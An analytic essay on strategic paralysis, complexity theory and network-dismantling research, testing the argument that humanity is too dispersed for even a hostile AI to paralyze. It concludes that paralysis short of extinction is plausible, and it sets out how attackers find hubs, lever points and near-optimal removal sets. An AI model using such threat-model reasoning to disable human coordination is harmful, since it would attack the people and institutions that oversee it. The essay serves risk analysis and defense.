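# Centralized and Decentralized Targets: The Limits of Paralysis Against Adaptive Systems

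## The argument and its terms

Strategic paralysis is a way of defeating an opponent without destroying it: disable whatever directs and connects it, and the rest, though largely intact, can no longer act. A common argument holds that this works on some opponents and fails on others, and that humanity is among those on which it fails. In steps:

1. Some targets can act only through a center, such as a commander, a headquarters or a main exchange.
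2. Disabling the center therefore disables the whole target.
3. Other targets have no such center, and they rebuild after losing members.
4. Strategic paralysis therefore fails against targets without a center.
5. Humanity has no center, and it rebuilds.
6. So nobody could paralyze humanity, not even a hostile AI.

The idea behind the first two steps dates from the years after the First World War, when the British writers J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart urged armies to strike at the enemy's brain. Hugh Trenchard and Billy Mitchell brought it into British and American air doctrine. In *John Boyd and John Warden*, Fadok (1995) traces it forward to two American colonels of the late twentieth century and defines strategic paralysis as a military option that "intends to disable rather than destroy the enemy".

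The claim about targets without a center is more recent. *The Advent of Netwar (Revisited)*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt's opening chapter in a 2001 book from the American research organization RAND, described an ideal network where everyone can talk to everyone and there is "no precise heart or head that can be targeted". In 2002, RAND's *It Takes a Network* applied the point to al-Qaeda, arguing that strategic bombing "means little" against a network and that most networks do not rely on one or even several great leaders. Brafman and Beckstrom's *The Starfish and the Spider* gives the popular version, in which a spider dies when it loses its head but a starfish regrows a lost leg, and the leg may grow into another starfish.

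Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, gives the clearest statement of the argument as it applies to humanity in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe them out. This hypothesis is about extinction, but a species could lose the power to act long before it died out.

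### Nine people in a star and in a ring

In a group of nine people who pass messages to one another, each person is a node, and two people who talk directly share a link. A hub is a node with far more links than most. In a star, one person talks to each of the other eight, who talk to nobody else, so there are eight links and one hub. In a ring, each person talks to two neighbors, so there are nine links and no hub.

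If the star loses its hub, none of the remaining eight people can reach each other. If it loses anyone else, the remaining eight can still reach one another in at most two steps. Whichever person the ring loses, the other eight form a line, and a message can still get from anyone to anyone, although the longest route grows from four steps to seven.

So far the argument holds up. But take two people away at random. The star keeps working unless one of the two was the hub, so it survives seven times in nine. The ring stays in one piece only if the two were neighbors, which happens one time in four. Against an attacker who knows the layout and strikes once, the ring is much the safer arrangement; against two random losses, the star is. (In large networks the same effects appear as thresholds, fractions of nodes whose loss breaks the whole into fragments.)

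More links would make the ring harder to split. If all nine people talk to one another, no number of removals can split the survivors, but the group needs 36 links and each member must maintain eight contacts. CREST's *Social Networks and Resilience*, an explainer from a British center for security research, therefore treats the density of links separately from their centralization. Extra links supply spare paths without creating a hub, but they also take effort, expose members to danger and help disinformation spread. Arquilla and Ronfeldt concede that the everyone-to-everyone network is the hardest kind to organize and sustain.

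An attacker can also target the links between an enemy's parts. John Boyd, one of the two colonels in Fadok's account, held that an enemy has many hubs and that their strength comes mostly from their connections with each other, so a strategist should try to stop them cooperating. Fadok expected in 1995 that as organizations grew flatter, attacks on command would give way to attacks on the channels between equals. This is a difficulty for step 4, because a target with no center may still depend on something that all its parts share. Paralysis theorists had proposed a way to attack such targets before the network argument became popular.

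Neither the star nor the ring shows who gives orders. The person in the middle of the star could be a general or a switchboard operator. In a hierarchy, orders come from above and a higher authority settles disputes. "Network" can loosely mean any set of nodes and links, which includes hierarchies. *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, 2008) uses the word more narrowly, for actors who deal with each other repeatedly over a long period, with no legitimate authority to arbitrate between them. A network in this narrow sense can still have hubs, and hubs bring back some hierarchy.

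Mixed structures are also common. A movement can have a council of equals at the top and strict chains of command below it, or the reverse. It is safer to classify a target by where its decisions and connections run than by what its members call it. A target is centralized if its decisions or connections pass through one or a few points, and decentralized if its parts can decide and act without a common center.

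### Four properties the argument merges

Calling a target decentralized tends to suggest four things at once, and they need separate names.

- Concentration: how much of the target's deciding and connecting passes through a few points.
- Replaceability: how easily someone or something else can take over the work of a lost part.
- Regenerative capacity: the rate at which the whole system makes good its losses.
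- Strategic capacity: the ability to choose aims, change tactics, negotiate and act together over time.

An army with a clear line of succession is highly centralized, and its commanders are replaceable. When a general dies, the next in rank takes over, and the soldiers already know whom to obey. *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026) draws on the political scientist Robert Pape to argue that even very centralized governments cannot run a modern war from the top minute by minute. Stalin's supreme command sent representatives to the front with authority to take charge on the spot. After an American drone killed the Taliban's leader in 2016, the movement appointed another and returned to power five years later. Iran's government also survived the death of its supreme leader in 2026.

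Bureaucracy, the most spider-like trait an organization can have, may even protect it. The political scientist Jenna Jordan, whose book is the subject of Texas National Security Review's *No Silver Bullets*, lists bureaucracy, popular support and ideology as factors that help terrorist groups survive the loss of a leader. Step 2 therefore needs a condition that its defenders seldom state. Disabling the center disables the whole only if nobody can take over its role in time.

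A crowd, by contrast, has no center and can lose almost any member with little effect, but it may also be unable to decide anything. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones describe this problem in the Quebec Liberation Front, a loose set of separatist cells, in October 1970. One cell kidnapped a British diplomat. Another, apparently not well informed of the plan, kidnapped Quebec's labor minister, Pierre Laporte. The first cell announced that the movement would free both hostages if the authorities met two of its demands, but the second insisted on all of them. The cells had no reliable way to agree, even though they had not been feuding. Laporte was dead before the year ended, and the movement lost its popular support.

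Decentralized groups do not always end up like this. Arquilla and Ronfeldt think a shared doctrine can substitute for a headquarters, because members who hold it deeply know what to do without orders. That may be right when the task is simple or the doctrine covers it. Doctrine helps less when circumstances change and somebody has to choose between two reasonable responses or make an offer to the other side.

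Replaceability and regenerative capacity are easier to confuse. Suppose any of the nine people can do any other's job, but the group recruits only two newcomers a year. An attacker who removes three people a year shrinks the group by one a year and empties it in nine years, whether it is a star or a ring. An attacker who removes two a year does not shrink it. The recruitment rate can also change. *A preliminary Theory of Dark Network Resilience* (Bakker, Raab and Milward, 2012) studies the armed wing of the African National Congress, the FARC guerrillas in Colombia and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, and sets out how shocks affect a group's resources and legitimacy as well as its ability to replace people.

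Regeneration also differs from redundancy, which means having spare copies or paths before an attack. "Resilience" often covers both. Duclos and Machiela, whose article Small Wars Journal summarizes, object to using the word as a catch-all in plans for resisting an occupier, and they distinguish the capacity to withstand a shock from the capacity to recover afterward. A group can have plenty of one and little of the other. Stockpiles run out, and a population that grows back quickly may still have lost something it needed while the damage was at its worst.

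John Warden, the second of Fadok's colonels, differs from his critics over speed. Warden divided an enemy into five rings, with the leadership in the middle, and called for strikes on all of them at nearly the same time. Fadok objects that the theory describes action against an enemy who does not respond. Warden replied that simultaneous strikes leave no time for a response. If he is right, an adaptive system, one whose parts change their behavior and links in response to what happens to them, has no chance to adapt. Fadok doubts that any real war is so free of reaction and friction. His doubt seems fair, but it concerns timing and applies equally to centralized and decentralized targets.

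### What the attacker wants

Whether an attack has failed depends on its purpose. An attacker may want to coerce the target into doing something, to disable it for a time, or to eliminate it. Warden's list, as Fadok summarizes it, is similar. A strategy of imposed cost makes resistance too damaging to continue. Paralysis makes resistance impossible, which leaves the attacker free to impose the policy it wants. Destruction makes the enemy's policy irrelevant, but Warden set it aside as rare, difficult and morally fraught.

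Coercion requires someone on the other side who can give in and enforce that decision. A centralized target usually has such a person, although killing its leader may not bring one to power. Yeganeh contrasts Venezuela, where Nicolás Maduro's successor put up only token resistance to American demands, with Iran, where the war went on. A decentralized target may have no such person. In Quebec, one cell could not offer terms that bound the other, so even a government ready to bargain could not rely on a settlement. Being bad at strategy can therefore make such a target nearly immune to coercion.

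Disabling a target temporarily requires much less than destroying it. Small Wars Journal's *The Starfish Caliphate* applies the starfish image to Islamic State and predicts that killing its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, would not bring the movement down. In the same passage, it acknowledges that the group needed a hierarchy to govern territory and handle oil revenue of millions of dollars a day, and that attacks on the hierarchy would "slow them down at best". That would not eliminate the movement, but it could be enough for an attacker who wants to stop the oil revenue for six months.

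Elimination is the hardest of the three, because the attacker has to reach everyone while the target needs only a remnant to survive. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Dispersal is therefore a strong defense against elimination. Yet the 800,000 survivors would have almost no functioning states, industry or medicine, and an attacker who wanted only to stop humanity from acting would have succeeded long before deaths reached that level. Much of the appeal of steps 5 and 6 comes from the difficulty of elimination, but their conclusion is about paralysis.

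### What the evidence can show

Models give exact answers about a structure, as in the case of the nine people, but we can't use them to determine whether a real target has that structure. Lambiotte (2025) found that work on attacking criminal networks often assumes accurate and complete maps of those networks. When the data were incomplete, decentralization made the attack strategies largely ineffective. This supports the argument, but the study found that simple measures could make centralized networks more resilient too.

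Laboratory experiments fill part of the gap, because the experimenter decides who can talk to whom and can trace a difference in results to that choice. But the groups are small, the sessions are short, and nobody has to live with the consequences for years.

There is plenty of data on leaders killed or captured in real conflicts. Jordan's dataset, according to Texas National Security Review, covers more than 1,000 such events against 180 terrorist groups. Such data can show how different types of groups fared on average. But attackers choose whom to strike and when, so the groups that lose leaders may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how long they last. The number of groups that survive is also weak evidence of whether they can still plan.

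Histories cover states and movements over decades, long enough to show how people adapt, but they are prone to selection bias. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones cite the political scientist Miles Kahler's warning that successful networks are easier to spot than failed ones. The ten cases that Arquilla and Ronfeldt list from 1994 to 2000 were all front-page news. They count five as substantial successes and three as limited ones. In the other two, Burma and the second Chechen war, the networks faced authoritarian governments willing to use a great deal of force. Networks that never made the front page might have a much worse record.

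Researchers can compare the same trade before and after police take down a criminal group or online market. Because police work within the law and on limited budgets, the results mostly concern temporary disabling. Failures in power and communication systems show how damage, including unintended damage, spreads along physical connections. But physical equipment cannot recruit or change plans, and repair crews usually come from outside the part that failed.

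Eradication campaigns against diseases and invasive species are the closest recorded examples of a total attacker, one who will not stop until every part of the target is gone. They provide good evidence about regeneration and the cost of reaching the last survivor, but very little about strategic capacity and none about coercion, because their targets cannot choose to surrender.

Only scenario studies treat humanity as a whole as the target. They have no outcomes to observe, so their results depend on what the analysts thought to include. Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and judged that this would be very hard but did not rule it out. The team deliberately excluded any catastrophe or social collapse short of extinction, a category that would include strategic paralysis.

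## What complexity theory says about attacking adaptive systems

Complexity theorists class armies, movements and societies as complex adaptive systems, meaning adaptive systems with many interacting parts, or agents, and deny that they work like machines. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) gives economies, ecosystems and immune systems as examples. An engineer with the blueprints can identify the part that stops a machine and can count on the other parts to behave as they did before. Strategists who plan to paralyze an enemy usually picture it in similar terms.

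Historian Alan Beyerchen's *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992) traces the objection to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. A linear system is proportional, meaning that doubling the cause doubles the effect. It is also additive, meaning that the whole equals the sum of its parts, so an analyst can solve a problem piece by piece and add up the answers. In Beyerchen's reading, Clausewitz understood that war is neither proportional nor additive.

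Paralysis theorists do not assume that effects are proportional to causes, since they promise that a small blow in the right place will disable a large army. But they still need to find the right place beforehand, and Beyerchen doubts that anyone can. A proverb tells of a shoe lost for want of a nail, and he argues that in war nobody can calculate in advance which nail on which shoe will matter. This objection concerns what the attacker can know. An enemy may have a critical part that nobody has identified, so the objection does not establish step 4 of the argument, that paralysis fails.

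### How adaptive systems respond to an attack

In Holland's account, each agent follows if-then rules, responding to a certain signal with a certain action, which may be a signal to others. The agents all act at once and need no central order. Suppose the nine people in the ring follow the rule that anyone who loses a contact asks around for somebody else who has lost one, and the two link up. When the ring loses one person, the other eight form a line. The question passes along the line until the two people at its ends find each other and close the ring again. The same rule doesn't help a star that has lost its hub, because the eight survivors have each lost their only contact and have nobody to ask. Local rules can replace a central order only if the survivors can still reach one another or have agreed beforehand on what to do.

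Feedback occurs when an effect influences its own cause. It can damp a disturbance or amplify it. Cole (2020), in *Clausewitz's Wondrous Yet Paradoxical Trinity*, describes a stable system as one in which damping keeps minor disturbances from growing into major ones. As an example of amplification, Beyerchen cites Clausewitz on the aftermath of a lost battle, when soldiers desert or abandon their weapons, morale falls, and lower morale leads to further losses.

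Cole borrows an example of amplification from economics. If everyone who receives money spends 80 percent of it, each dollar leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 dollars of spending. The same sum can describe a rout. If each deserter leads an average of r others to desert, 100 initial desertions become 100/(1 − r) in all, which is 200 when r is 0.5 and 500 when r is 0.8. Once r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and desertion can spread through the whole army.

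The response is also nonlinear. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 50 desertions, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds more than 1,300. An attacker whose first few blows have little effect therefore can't tell whether the army is sturdy or close to breaking. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because a defeat might, as Clausewitz allowed, rouse forces on the losing side that would otherwise have stayed dormant.

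Emergence means that the whole behaves in ways that nobody could find by studying the parts one at a time. For Cole, this separates complex systems from merely complicated ones, which an analyst can understand by taking them apart. Emergence can do harm, though military writers tend to count it as a strength. If an attack removes two people from the ring who are not neighbors, leaving a line of three and a line of four, each line closes into its own ring under the rule above. Each person's repair is sensible, but once all seven have two contacts again, nobody has a reason to search further and the group stays split.

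The parts also change in response to attack. Clausewitz wrote that in war, unlike in crafts that work on inert material, "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts." But learning under attack is hard. Holland identifies two problems that any adaptive agent must solve. It must work out which of its earlier actions led to the result, as a chess player who has lost must work out which move was the mistake. Then it must find a better rule, and rules invented at random are nearly always useless. A movement that loses three organizers in a month may not know whether it lost them because of an informer, a telephone or bad luck, so it may fix the wrong thing.

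In the primer that opens Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore, describes three levels of adaptation, taken from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. An organization can respond within its existing picture of the world, which takes days or months. It can replace that picture, which usually takes longer. If the picture keeps failing, the organization may die out. Success at any level depends largely on how fast the organization adapts compared with how fast its surroundings change. Warden's plan for simultaneous strikes relied on changing the enemy's surroundings faster than the enemy could adapt.

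### John Boyd and the doctrine writers

Boyd, the other colonel in Fadok's account, studied this science for two decades and brought it into military thought. He regarded platoons, armies, businesses and societies all as complex adaptive systems. Osinga explains that such systems owe their robustness to a mixture of tight and loose connections, which lets activity take another route when one path fails. (His source for this is an article by Marion and Bacon with the title *Organizational Extinction and Complex Systems*.)

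Boyd inferred that an attacker could still paralyze these enemies and should do so by isolating them. A living system survives by exchanging information, matter and energy with its surroundings. He thought an enemy cut off from its surroundings would respond late, act on bad information and gradually break down. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, sums up Boyd's view of such systems as "resilient until they were isolated". Boyd therefore advised stopping an enemy's hubs from cooperating, which would leave what he called "many noncooperative conflicting centers of gravity". The units might all survive but no longer form a system.

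This undercuts the idea that having no center is itself a protection, since for Boyd it could be a symptom of defeat. He wanted small units on his own side to act freely while being held together by mutual trust, shared training, common doctrine and clear objectives. Those take years to build, and an enemy doesn't acquire them when it loses its headquarters and its parts lose touch with each other.

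Boyd's ideas informed the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*. A review in Small Wars Journal also finds his emphasis on constant adaptation in the American counterinsurgency manual FM 3-24, and adds that the strategist David Kilcullen analyzed al-Qaeda as a complex adaptive system. *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Development of Force Structures* (Murphy, 2014), by an Air Force mathematician, applies the same label to the military forces that states buy and maintain, including the Air Force's own aircraft. If the label fits al-Qaeda, a platoon and the U.S. Air Force, a strategist can't use it to identify which enemies he could paralyze.

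### Political and operational centers

Robert Pape had similar doubts about paralysis, though he didn't use complexity theory. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), he separates three ways an air force might attack a government: killing its leaders, provoking its overthrow, and cutting it off from its forces. The last assumes that the forces need constant direction. Yeganeh, following Pape, holds that they don't, because even a highly centralized government has to distribute military decisions.

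Political and operational centralization are therefore different. A dictator may decide alone whether to go to war and still leave thousands of officers to decide where to shoot. Governments can extend this through pre-delegation, authorizing subordinates in advance to act when cut off from their superiors, as Iran's planners had done before the 2026 war. Step 1 of the argument does not account for a state that is politically centralized but operationally decentralized.

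Pre-delegation preserves only some of what the center did. A colonel without orders can keep holding a bridge, but he can't sign a ceasefire or move the army to another front. An attacker who removes the political center may therefore stop the enemy from changing its plans but fail to force a surrender.

Pape judged that the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1991 failed to kill Saddam Hussein, overthrow him or isolate him from his army. This is good evidence that isolating a government is hard, but weaker evidence about distributed command, because Iraqi units never had to fight without direction from Baghdad.

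### Networks and many-headed movements

Arquilla and Ronfeldt argue that networks have strengths besides lacking a leader to attack. In 1993 they coined the word "netwar" for conflict, short of conventional war, in which the combatants organize as networks and choose doctrine and technology that suit this structure. They think hierarchies have trouble fighting such opponents and that governments must build their own networks to do it. The characteristic tactic of netwar is swarming, in which small scattered groups converge on a target from several directions and then disperse.

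In their account, a network's strength depends on more than its layout. Besides a shared doctrine, members need suitable technology, personal ties, and a story they believe about why they are fighting. But all the groups share these things, so an opponent who discredited the story would weaken every group at once, even though none is in charge of the others.

The anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine had described a similar structure three decades earlier, after studying the Pentecostal revival and the Black Power movement in the United States. They found that both movements were segmented, many-headed and networked. Each consisted of many groups that split, merged, grew and died out. Each had several leaders, often rivals, none of whom could command the whole movement. Overlapping memberships, traveling speakers, shared reading and common enemies linked the groups. Popular writers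 have since found much the same pattern in Apache resistance.

Gerlach and Hine argued that this structure should be hard to suppress. Each group can support itself, so one can fail without bringing down its neighbors. Because groups duplicate each other's work, others can continue it if one disappears. They also try different tactics and can copy whatever works. Cole, drawing on the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Michael Cohen, describes the same process in general terms, saying that a system needs variety, interaction and some means of selection to adapt. Groups can adapt much faster by copying successful tactics than by waiting for unsuccessful groups to die out.

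These mechanisms are plausible, but Gerlach and Hine derived them from Pentecostalism and Black Power while both movements were growing. Nobody was trying to destroy Pentecostalism, whereas the FBI worked from 1967 to set Black Power groups against one another. By the mid-1970s much of the Black Power movement had broken up, though it is hard to establish how much of this the FBI caused. Rivalry among leaders makes a movement harder to disable by removing its leaders, but it also gives an opponent divisions to exploit.

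### Metaphors, predictions and sudden collapse

Much of this literature is metaphor, as some writers in the field acknowledge. *Strategy for a Complex Age* (Carr, 2025) describes complexity as a conceptual framework for strategists rather than a formal scientific method. Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, which stood for popular passion, chance and policy. Beyerchen points out that a real pendulum released over three magnets never traces quite the same path twice. The image is apt, but nobody can measure the pull of popular passion the way a physicist measures a magnet's.

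Boyd's use of the second law of thermodynamics is more doubtful. Under this law, disorder cannot decrease in a system that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. Soldiers in a garrison that has lost its radio still eat, breathe and talk, so the law does not imply that the garrison will become disordered. Osinga reports that critics have called this side of Boyd's work pseudoscience and argument by analogy. He defends its substance but concedes that Boyd's survey of history was selective.

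Some of the claims do predict things that a researcher could observe:

- A target that has lost members should change its tactics or contacts, and do so in ways that reduce later losses.
- Units out of contact should act at cross-purposes more often as time passes, and less often if they trained together.
- Forecasts of a campaign's outcome should get much worse the further ahead they look.
- Repeated blows of the same size should have unequal effects, with long stretches of little change and occasional sharp breaks.

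None of these implies that the target will survive, and the last is a reason not to assume it will. Beyerchen writes that a complex system may stay stable or may suddenly cross a threshold and behave quite differently, and that the cause can be imperceptibly small. Cole also allows for tipping points, at which one agent's response sets off the next, and so on through the population. The connections that carry help and information can also carry panic. Holland observes in *Complex Adaptive Systems* that such systems survive only if they keep adapting to constantly changing surroundings. An enemy could therefore do them serious harm just by slowing their learning.

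Holland also argues that systems without central direction can have critical points. In a 1995 passage that Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Hidden order* (2014) quotes, he writes that complex adaptive systems hold together without a central director and appear to have lever points, where a small input produces a large, directed change. By 2006 he was making the stronger claim that every such system anyone had studied carefully had them. His example is a vaccine, a simple intervention that produces a lasting change in an immune system. Lever points need not be members of the system, although self-organizing networks often grow hubs.

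Holland adds that "there is no theory that tells us where or how to look" for lever points. This is the best support complexity theory gives to the network argument, since attackers cannot deliberately target lever points they cannot find. But they may be able to find them without a theory, by trial and error. Physicians vaccinated against smallpox long before anyone understood the immune system, because they had noticed what worked. Carr argues that strategists in complex settings have to learn in the same way, by acting and then studying the response. An attacker who can try repeatedly might therefore find a lever point that a single attempt would miss, although each attempt also gives the target a chance to learn.

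## Network models: which structures fall apart under attack

In 1964 Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, published *On Distributed Communications Networks*, a study of how the American military could keep exchanging messages after a nuclear attack. He compared three layouts. In a centralized network, every station connects to one switching center, forming a star. In a decentralized network, several stars connect through their centers. In a distributed network, each station connects only to its neighbors, like the knots in a fishing net, and no station is a center. Baran's "decentralized" network therefore has several hubs, and only his "distributed" network resembles Arquilla and Ronfeldt's ideal.

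Baran counted a station as a survivor only if it escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of connected stations. He simulated attacks that destroyed stations at random, which is a fair test of a distributed network because no station matters much more than any other. A network with the fewest possible links soon broke into disconnected groups. With about three links for every station, nearly all the stations that escaped destruction could still reach one another, even after very heavy losses.

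So a network without hubs can be extremely hard to break. But Baran was proposing a network for the military to build, and a planner would have had to keep hubs out of it. Most of the networks in the argument about paralysis, from insurgencies to humanity itself, have no planner to do this.

### Random loss and deliberate attack

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two networks with different structures. Each had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, an average of four links per node. They made the first by linking pairs of nodes at random. Nearly every node had close to the average number of links, so the network was homogeneous. They grew the second one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. Nodes that gained a small lead early therefore tended to extend it, which produced a few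 hubs among a great many nodes with two or three links. In a smaller pair of networks, with 130 nodes each, the five best-connected nodes reached 27 percent of the homogeneous network and more than 60 percent of the one with hubs.

The physicists then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average distance between those that remained. Random removals steadily increased distances in the homogeneous network. Randomly removing as many as 5 percent of the nodes did not change distances in the hub-dominated network, because a random removal almost always hits a node with few links. Removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled distances in that network, and removing the best-connected 18 percent or so broke it into many small pieces.

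Real networks gave similar results. One map of the Internet had 6,209 nodes, each a separately run network. Removing 2.5 percent of the nodes at random left the distances between the others unchanged, but removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled them. The map fell apart when about 3 percent of the nodes were removed, starting with the best connected, and a sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart at 6.7 percent. Albert and colleagues concluded that attacks could do more damage to a network with no central management, contrary to what most people had assumed.

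Three percent of the Internet map is nearly 190 networks, and 6.7 percent of the web sample is almost 22,000 pages, so an attacker who could remove only one or two nodes would have achieved little against either. A hub-dominated network is harder to destroy than a star, which falls apart when its center is removed, but easier to destroy than Baran's fishing net.

Average distance is also hard to use when a network is breaking up, because the distance between two nodes in different pieces is undefined. If a researcher measures only the largest piece, the average can fall as that piece shrinks, making the broken network seem to improve. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, avoided this by averaging the inverse of each distance and counting pairs with no route between them as zero. They found the same contrast between random loss and attack, including in hub-dominated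 networks that, like many real networks, have tightly knit neighborhoods.

### The breaking point

Large networks break at a threshold, and a short argument shows where it lies. Let k be the number of links a node has, and let angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. Someone who follows a randomly chosen link will tend to arrive at a node with more links than average, because a node with ten links sits at the end of ten times as many links as a node with one. The node at the end has on average

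κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

links. One of these is the link just followed, so κ − 1 lead onward. If κ − 1 is greater than 1, each step reaches more new nodes than the step before, and the exploration goes on to cover a sizable share of the network. That share is the giant component, the largest set of nodes still connected to one another. If κ − 1 is less than 1, the exploration dies out and the network consists of small pieces. A giant component therefore exists when κ is greater than 2.

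Now suppose that a fraction f of the nodes disappears at random. Each onward link leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − f, so the giant component vanishes when (1 − f)(κ − 1) = 1. Rearranged, this is

f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1),

where κ is the value before the losses. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, published the formula in 2000, and they credit Molloy and Reed with having derived the condition on κ earlier.

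In a random network with an average of four links per node, the mean of k² is 4² + 4 = 20. So κ = 20/4 = 5 and f = 1 − 1/(5 − 1) = 0.75. The network holds together until random losses reach three quarters of its nodes. The survey *Network resilience* (2020) gives the same result in the shorter form 1 − 1/⟨k⟩.

This disagrees with the original experiment. The 2000 preprint put the breaking point of the homogeneous network, which also had four links per node, at 28 percent for both random losses and attacks. Nature printed an *Erratum* (2001) to the article the following January. *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, a later review by two of the three physicists, Albert and Barabási, gives the formula that leads to 75 percent, so the 28 percent figure for random loss is best ignored. The review also reports that a random network breaks much sooner when an attacker removes its best-connected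 nodes. A method it describes for calculating such attacks puts the threshold for the homogeneous network, which has no real hubs, at about 36 percent, roughly half its tolerance for random loss. For the hub-dominated network, the method gives about 17 percent, close to the 18 percent in the simulation.

Hubs raise κ because squaring the number of links gives them extra weight. Suppose a very large network is wired at random, with two links at 99 percent of the nodes and 202 at the other 1 percent. The average number of links is again four, but the mean of k² is 412, so κ is 103 and a giant component lasts until random losses reach about 99 percent. Removing only the hubs, 1 percent of the nodes, also destroys it. The hubs hold slightly over half of all link ends, and a path that reaches any other node has only one onward link to follow. With the hubs gone, that link leads to a surviving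 node less than half the time.

However, a network can keep a giant component and still be useless to most of its members. After a random loss of 90 percent of its nodes, this network still has a giant component, but only about 11 percent of the surviving nodes belong to it. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the Internet would keep a giant component until random failures had destroyed over 99 percent of its nodes, but they also found that the component would thin out long before then.

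The formula also assumes that links form at random and rarely close into short loops. In a large square grid, like Baran's simpler layouts, every node has four links, and the formula puts the breaking point at 67 percent. The true figure is about 41 percent, because many links lead back to nodes already reached. Groups of friends also have many such loops, so the formula probably overstates their breaking point too.

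A year later the same team, Cohen, Erez and colleagues, calculated in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* what happens when an attacker removes the best-connected nodes first. They assumed that the number of nodes with k links is proportional to a power of k, roughly k to the minus 2.5 for the Internet. The top 1 percent of nodes then hold about 22 percent of all link ends. Across the range of powers they studied, hub-dominated networks broke after losing a small fraction of their nodes. Routes also became far longer before the networks broke. In a well-connected network, distance grows like the logarithm of the number of nodes, but close to the breaking point it grows like the square root. A message crossing a network of 10,000 nodes might then need on the order of a hundred steps, up from fewer than ten. An attacker who only wants to slow the other side down can therefore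 stop well short of the breaking point.

### Hubs without a planner

In the network that Albert and colleagues grew, hubs emerged without a planner as each new node followed one simple rule. A network that grows this way may have critical points precisely because no planner kept them out. This result is the most important in this literature for the argument about paralysis, because people who call a system "self-organized" often infer that it has no critical points.

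One reason to expect hubs is that they bring benefits. Before the attack, the hub-dominated network had shorter distances than the homogeneous one with the same number of links. People who join a movement and want news quickly have good reason to contact someone who already knows everyone, but doing so makes the movement depend more heavily on a few members.

Albert and Barabási report the same pattern in food webs, in which the nodes are species and the links show which eats which. By the random-loss formula, these webs would stay in one piece until about 95 percent of their species had disappeared. When researchers removed the best-connected species first, the webs fell apart after about 20 percent were gone, and many other species lost everything they fed on. Although these webs evolved without a plan, they still contain species that the rest can't easily do without.

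Not every unplanned network grows large hubs, though. The growth rule works only if newcomers can find the popular nodes and those nodes can keep accepting links. People have limited time for contacts, and members of a secret group have reason to avoid anyone who knows everybody. Albert and Barabási note that limits on capacity prevent the largest hubs from forming, and that some real networks have far fewer of them than the growth model would produce. Police records show that criminal networks vary considerably in this respect. Analysts have to measure whether a given target has hubs, because the lack of a founder or headquarters does not settle it.

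As with the star, these models show who is connected to whom but not who gives the orders, so losing a hub might split a movement without removing its strategist.

### The smallest set of removals

In physics, the network dismantling problem is to find the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves no large connected piece. Defenders study it to learn which connections to protect, and health officials face a version of it when they decide whom to vaccinate first.

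Finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal would split a network is hard because the effect of removing one node depends on which others are removed. Two hubs that serve the same neighbors may back each other up, so losing one does little damage but losing both does a great deal. In the ring of nine, everybody has two links, so ranking people by their number of links can't show which pairs would split the group. To be sure of the best answer, an analyst might have to compare whole sets of nodes, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten nodes from a hundred. Computer scientists class the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method is both fast on every large network and certain to find the smallest set.

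The difficulty of finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal would break up a network gives the network little protection, because an attacker can use a good approximation. *NETBREAKER* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods on 185 real networks, the largest of which had about 1.7 million nodes. To shrink the largest connected piece to a tenth of the original network, random removal had to take a median of 77 percent of the nodes, while the top-ranked methods needed about 11 percent. A defender can't treat 11 percent as a safe minimum, because nobody can rule out a smaller set.

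*Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) examined how networks collapse when links are removed but nodes are left in place. When the links were removed in a nearly optimal way, the giant component stayed almost intact for a long time and then collapsed abruptly. In random networks with four links per node, it collapsed after about 51 percent of the links were removed.

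The figure is close to half because 10,000 nodes can be connected with as few as 9,999 links, so a network with 20,000 links has about 10,000 to spare. A very efficient attack removes the spare links while every node can still reach every other. Once they are gone, each remaining link is the only route between two parts of the network, and losing a few more breaks the network up.

Cirigliano and colleagues found the same kind of collapse in random and hub-dominated networks, and their simulations on 217 real networks suggested that it is general. The attack erased the differences between the networks before the final break. In a network that starts in one piece, the breaking point depends on the average number of links per node, whether or not it has hubs. Low concentration therefore helps little against this attacker, and the main defense is having many spare links.

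The finding should also worry defenders because the usual measure of a network's health, how much of it is still connected, hardly changed in these simulations until the collapse. Desertion in Clausewitz's beaten army was deceptive in the same way. Cirigliano and colleagues conclude that defenders need new warning signs.

### The real Internet

In *The "Robust Yet Fragile" Nature of the Internet* (2005), John Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology, and his colleagues disputed the claim that the Internet depends on a few vulnerable hubs. A router, the device that forwards traffic, can handle a few very fast connections or many slow ones, but not many fast ones. Engineers therefore build the core of the network from fast routers with few links. The routers with the most links are mostly near the edge, where they collect traffic from customers. If one of those fails,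 its customers lose service but the rest of the Internet keeps working.

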